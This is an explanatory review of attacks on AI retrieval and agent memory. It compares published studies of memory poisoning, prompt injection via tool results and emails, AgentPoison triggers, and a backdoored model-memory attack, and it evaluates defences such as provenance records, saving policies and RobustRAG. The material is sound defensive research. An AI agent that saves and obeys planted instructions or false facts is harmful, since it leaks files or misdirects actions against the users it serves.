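Adding secret text to each question resembles the keyed repair for Bloom filters but is much weaker. The permutation in that repair destroys any relation between similar items that an adversary could exploit. A semantic cache has to preserve that relation, so two questions with similar embeddings often still have similar embeddings after the same text is added to both. A cache that matched only identical questions could use the full repair, but it would no longer match paraphrases.

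### Applying the theorems to deployed systems

The Bloom filter results apply most directly, since common databases use these filters. Almashaqbeh and colleagues cite evidence that deliberate false positives can make lookups up to eight times slower in Meta's RocksDB and up to twice as slow in Google's LevelDB. With keyed hashing, an adversary would find new false positives no more often than by chance, provided the key stays secret and the adversary sees only the filter's answers. This protection also holds when users add items between queries.

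If the hashing doesn't use a secret key, an adversary may not need to send any queries. Anyone who knows a filter's contents and hash functions can compute its false positives on their own computer. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a model that uses Engram's hashed tables can work out which phrases share rows.

The theorems for locality-sensitive hashing are harder to apply to the searches that supply language models with documents. Many of these searches use graph indexes, which neither Kapralov and colleagues' attack nor Andoni and colleagues' defences cover. The adversary in the attack can also submit any vector and see which one comes back, whereas a chatbot's users submit text, which the embedding model turns into a vector, and see only the written answer. This makes it harder to change one coordinate at a time, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because attacks on semantic caches show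 that people can steer embeddings through text.

Andoni and colleagues' proofs also assume that the adversary chooses all additions and deletions before the queries begin. They therefore don't cover an agent that saves notes during a conversation, because its new entries depend on earlier answers.

All the guarantees for nearest-neighbour search also take the embeddings as given, so they cover only misses by the index. Comparing the query with every stored vector would prevent those misses, but an adversary could still look for questions whose nearest passage is the wrong one.

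## What happens when an adversary can write to the memory?

An adversary who can add entries to the memory can do harm even when the search works correctly, whereas one who can only choose queries has to find a query that makes the search fail. Suppose an assistant manages a user's email and saves useful facts for later. A stranger writes to say that a colleague's email address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. Weeks later, when the user asks it to send that colleague a contract, the assistant retrieves the saved address and sends the contract to the stranger. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) uses a similar case to illustrate memory poisoning, which means placing false or hostile entries in a store so that a later search retrieves them.

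### Three stages that can each fail

The stranger succeeds only if the memory system saves the false address, a later search retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*.

An attacker can't be sure that hostile text will be saved intact, because many memory systems don't store text word for word. They summarise it, extract facts from it or merge it with existing entries, which can remove the harmful part or make the entry harder to find. Zang and colleagues ran four published attacks on four memory systems. When they put the hostile text straight into the store, later searches retrieved it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% when the memory system processed the text first.

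An agent may also ignore what it retrieves. In tests of an older attack called MINJA, searches returned an entry derived from the hostile text in 87.6% of cases, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 48.2%. Part of the difference arose because the harmful part of the text survived saving in only 58.3% of cases, so some retrieved entries were harmless.

A false entry can match a question as closely as a true one, so better retrieval does not protect against it. The guarantees for nearest-neighbour search don't help either, because a search that returns the closest entry has worked correctly even if that entry is false.

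Retrieving more memories can make answers worse when an adversary has added false ones. In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, an open-source memory system, by storing false answers to test questions alongside the true memories. They scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the false entries, retrieving 30 memories per question instead of 10 raised the score from 23.6 to 25.6. With them, the same change lowered it from 12.0 to 10.2. Even with 10 memories, the search returned at least one false entry for 98.6% of the questions.

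### Early attacks and the access they assumed

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) attacked retrieval-augmented generation, assuming that the attacker could add passages to the document collection and knew which question to target. Adding passages is realistic for a collection drawn from pages that anyone can edit, but less so for a company's staff handbook. With five malicious passages per targeted question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

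*AgentPoison* (2024) targeted agents and assumed an attacker with more access, who could write entries directly into the agent's memory. The agent retrieved these entries when a user's request contained a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, although hostile entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory. Zang and colleagues object that attackers often can't write to an agent's memory directly. Most of the 2026 studies therefore assume that the attacker only places text where the agent will read it and relies on the agent to save it.

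### Six kinds of attack on two agents

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B. Their attacker is an outsider who can put text in a web page, document, email or tool result, but can't see the memory, write messages as the user or find out which model the agent runs. After each task, the researchers checked the memory for the hostile entry, then started a new session with a related request to see whether the entry affected the agent's behaviour.

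The table gives their results, as percentages, for six kinds of attack. OpenClaw doesn't turn completed tasks into saved procedures, so the last kind doesn't apply to it.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: entry saved | OpenClaw: saved entry had an effect | HERMES: entry saved | HERMES: saved entry had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
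| Instruction that depends on the user's next reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeated claim that survives summarising | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False fact that looks like ordinary information | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False record of an earlier success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Hostile step in a task saved as a procedure | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

The paper's main figure, an average attack success rate of 50.46%, is the share of attempts that saved a hostile entry to memory, whether or not the entry later led to a harmful action. An average of 41.05% of the saved entries later had an effect. Both averages give equal weight to two very different agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack suggests that about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw changed its later behaviour, compared with about 43% on HERMES.

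Both agents used the same language model, so the difference must come from how they are built. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent remember more also make it easier to poison.

These rates may not carry over exactly to deployed agents. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text next to the user's request, so the agent didn't have to fetch it, and labeled it as untrusted. The label could make the agent more cautious than in normal use.

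### One false memory per question

Piehl and colleagues tested the memory systems A-MEM and Mem0 with the language models Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss 20B. Adding one false memory for each targeted question lowered F1 by 40% to 52%, and adding two lowered it by 47% to 62%.

These losses are relative, and the scores were low to begin with. With Mem0 and Llama 3.2, for example, the average score across four question types fell from 20.5 to 11.5. The researchers also targeted many questions at once, so false entries made up about a tenth of the memory.

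The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the search system, but must know the questions in advance and be able to get text saved through normal use. Zang and colleagues point out that the attacker's messages must reach a memory the victim also uses, which can happen when several people share an agent.

Some of the attacks didn't require knowing the questions. In one, Piehl and colleagues added meaningless text with embeddings close to those of real memories, which lowered Mem0's score by 44%. Since the text made no claims that could mislead the model, it probably lowered the score by displacing useful memories from the ten results.

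### Following a hostile entry through later tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five complete memory systems over long series of tasks. In the main tests, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 3 to 35 sessions of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker added text to one tool result in the first session and did nothing after that.

The table gives percentages from 93 runs. In each cell, the first number is for a basic version of the hostile text and the second is for a version the researchers refined for that memory system.

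| Memory system | Entry saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100.0 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
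| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

The systems stopped the attack at different stages. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving, and this step often removed the hostile text. Graphiti saved the text almost every time but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the full hostile text, but its search returned short facts about how people and things are related, which didn't include the text.

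In Letta, refining the text had little effect on whether the agent saved or retrieved it. But in tasks where the agent did retrieve the text, refining it raised the rate at which the agent obeyed it from 24% to 64%.

Hostile content can also spread to other entries. An agent that follows a hostile instruction may save a record of having done so, and a later search can retrieve that record too. With the refined text, in 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved hostile content, at least some of it came from entries that the system had written or changed after the attack. Deleting the original entry would therefore not be enough to remove the hostile content.

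A memory that already holds a lot of ordinary material is harder to poison. Yang and colleagues filled each system with about 48 earlier conversations before a longer series of mixed tasks. Letta then retrieved hostile content in 7.9% of later tasks, compared with 55.7% without the conversations, and the agent never did what the attacker wanted. In Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of runs had at least one affected task. The 45.2% figure matters more to someone whose agent might leak a confidential file, because a single leak would expose it.

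### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The five studies tested different systems and models, gave the attacker different access and measured different things.

| Study | Memory systems or agents | Language models | What the attacker can do | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw, HERMES | GPT-OSS-120B | Place text in content the agent reads | Hostile entries saved |
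| Piehl and colleagues | A-MEM, Mem0 | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-oss 20B | Get text saved through normal use, knowing the question | Relative loss in F1 |
| Yang and colleagues | A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0, Memora | GPT-5.6 Luna, with three others in some tests | Add text to one tool result | Later tasks or runs affected |
| Zang and colleagues | Four memory systems in three agent frameworks | Mainly GPT-5.4 | Publish text that the agent may find, after preparing it on a local copy of a similar system | Attempts that changed the agent's behaviour |
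| Torres and colleagues | A-MEM, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta, MemoryOS | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | Send emails and calendar invitations | Entries saved, and entries that changed behaviour |

Which memory system is more vulnerable depends on the attack. Piehl and colleagues found Mem0 much easier to damage than A-MEM. For example, false claims that the memory held no information on a subject lowered Mem0's score by 73% and A-MEM's by 14%. In MemoryDojo, however, A-MEM was the more vulnerable of the two. Mem0 may be better than A-MEM at discarding planted instructions but worse at answering questions when its memory is full of misleading entries.

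The same attack can also give very different results in a new setting. When Piehl and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to agents' memories, it lowered F1 by only 4 to 13%. The 90% reported for the original attack is the share of targeted questions for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, so the two figures cannot be converted into each other.

### Cases in deployed products

Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's Defender security team described one such practice in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026). Companies put buttons on their websites that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking the button also passed the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The report documents attempts but doesn't establish how often they changed an assistant's recommendations.

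In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published a demonstration involving Amazon Bedrock in which a hostile web page planted instructions that stayed in an agent's memory across sessions. The researchers had set up the agent themselves and did not attack a customer.

### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance record stores the source of an entry alongside its content. If the assistant had stored the colleague's address with a note that it came from an unknown sender, it could ask the user to confirm the address before sending a contract. Dash and colleagues recommend such records and suggest ranking entries from untrusted sources lower or keeping them separate, but they didn't test this.

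Zang and colleagues did test a simple version, which labelled memories from tools as untrusted and told the agent to give them less weight. Across four setups, their attack got the agent to act on malicious memories in 67 to 73% of attempts without a defence and 51 to 56% with the labels. The labels hardly changed how often the agent retrieved those memories.

Ordinary software could enforce a stricter rule, such as never sending a contract to an address that came only from an outside email, but that would also block real changes of address until the user confirmed them. A record of the source also doesn't make the content true, since a trusted colleague can be mistaken or lose control of an email account.

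The origin of a model's weights also matters. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *BADENGRAM* that a model's built-in memory parameters can carry hidden behaviour while the rest of the model is unchanged. Checking all of a model's files against a list signed by the publisher detects later tampering, but not a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

### Limiting what the agent may save

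One way to keep hostile text out of memory is to scan everything the agent reads. Dash and colleagues tried four tools for detecting prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that a model processes. PromptArmor had the best balance, catching 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. In tests by Torres and colleagues, a version of PromptArmor caught 85% of hostile emails written as commands and 6% of those written as polite statements of fact.

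Torres and colleagues proposed judging each entry before saving it. In the middle of their three levels of strictness, a language model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule combines them:

- usefulness = 0.6 × (likely future use) + 0.4 × (trust in the information), which must be above 0.4
- risk = (type of content) × (1 − reliability of the source), which must be below 0.6

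An instruction scores 1 for type, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An untrusted email scores 0.2 for reliability. An instruction in such an email therefore has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the rule rejects it. The stranger's false address has a risk of only 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If the judge considers the address essential for future tasks, its usefulness is at least 0.6, even with no trust in the information, so the rule saves the address.

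This weakness probably helps explain the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the middle level let in 70 to 84% of the hostile entries, all of which were worded as facts or polite requests.

The strictest level uses a list of seven questions and rejects any entry that the judge rates as potentially harmful. A second judge then checks whether the text has manipulated the first. The effectiveness of this defence depends on the model that applies it. The strictest level let in an average of 15% of hostile entries with three of the language models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the longer list poorly.

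### Filtering at retrieval

A second check can happen when the agent retrieves an entry. Torres and colleagues used a language model to remove retrieved memories that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Without a defence, agents saved about 98% of the hostile entries, and about 60% changed the agent's behaviour. With the strictest saving policy and the retrieval filter together, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with three of the models, and about 20% with Llama 3.1 8B.

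Usefulness fell only slightly in the researchers' own test, which simulated five days of office work. For A-MEM, the strictest settings lowered F1 by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop could be larger in a real office if important information often came from people the system didn't recognize.

The most effective of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tested looks for contradictory memories and merges them. It reduced the success rate of their attack from 67–73% to 41–48%. The test suited this defence because the memory already held the correct answers. An agent that had never saved the colleague's real address would have nothing to compare with the false one. Even if it had saved the real address, the contradiction alone would not show whether the new address was false or a genuine update.

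Giving less weight to older memories was less effective. After 100 more sessions, the attack still succeeded 57 to 66% of the time when the new memories were about other subjects, and 49 to 59% when they were about the same subject.

### Answering from separate passages

Unlike these defences, RobustRAG, introduced by Xiang and colleagues in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), comes with a guarantee. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a hostile passage can't affect how the model interprets the others. The system then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one passage.

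In a simplified version, the model answers from each passage separately, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the search returns ten passages. Four lead to the right answer, one leads to a wrong answer, and the model finds no answer in the other five. An attacker who gets one hostile passage into the top ten can push out a correct passage and add a vote for the wrong answer. The right answer still wins, three to two. In general, the right answer is safe from *b* hostile passages if its lead over every other answer is greater than 2*b*. Here the lead is three, so the answer is safe from one hostile passage but not from two.

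RobustRAG's guarantee has the same form, although its methods for combining free text are more complicated. For some questions, the researchers can prove that the answer stays accurate whatever the attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The main experiments assumed one hostile passage among ten. PoisonedRAG added five hostile passages per question, more than this setting covers.

This approach works less well on questions that few passages answer. If only two of the ten passages contain the answer, the lead is at most two, and a single hostile passage can force a tie. A system that answered only when the lead was safe would have to decline such questions, even when nobody had attacked it. Answering from separate passages also makes it hard to combine facts. If one passage names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, neither passage alone shows where the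 company's founder was born.

These limits matter especially for agents, which often have only one note about a given fact. If the assistant saved the address of its user's colleague only once, a vote offers no protection. The method is better suited to large document collections where many independent sources repeat the same facts.

### Attackers who know the defence

RobustRAG's proof covers an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. None of the experiments on the other defences tested such an attacker. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their defence only against attackers who were unaware of it. Zang and colleagues prepared their hostile text on undefended systems and then used it unchanged against defended ones. Dash and colleagues ran the detection tools on a fixed set of attacks, and Yang and colleagues tested no defences.

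A determined attacker would therefore probably succeed more often than the rates reported with these defences in place. In MemoryDojo, refining the hostile text for Mem0 raised the share of affected tasks from 7.9% to 21.0%. An attacker could refine text against a saving policy or a retrieval filter in the same way, particularly if the defence relies on a language model that the attacker can also run.
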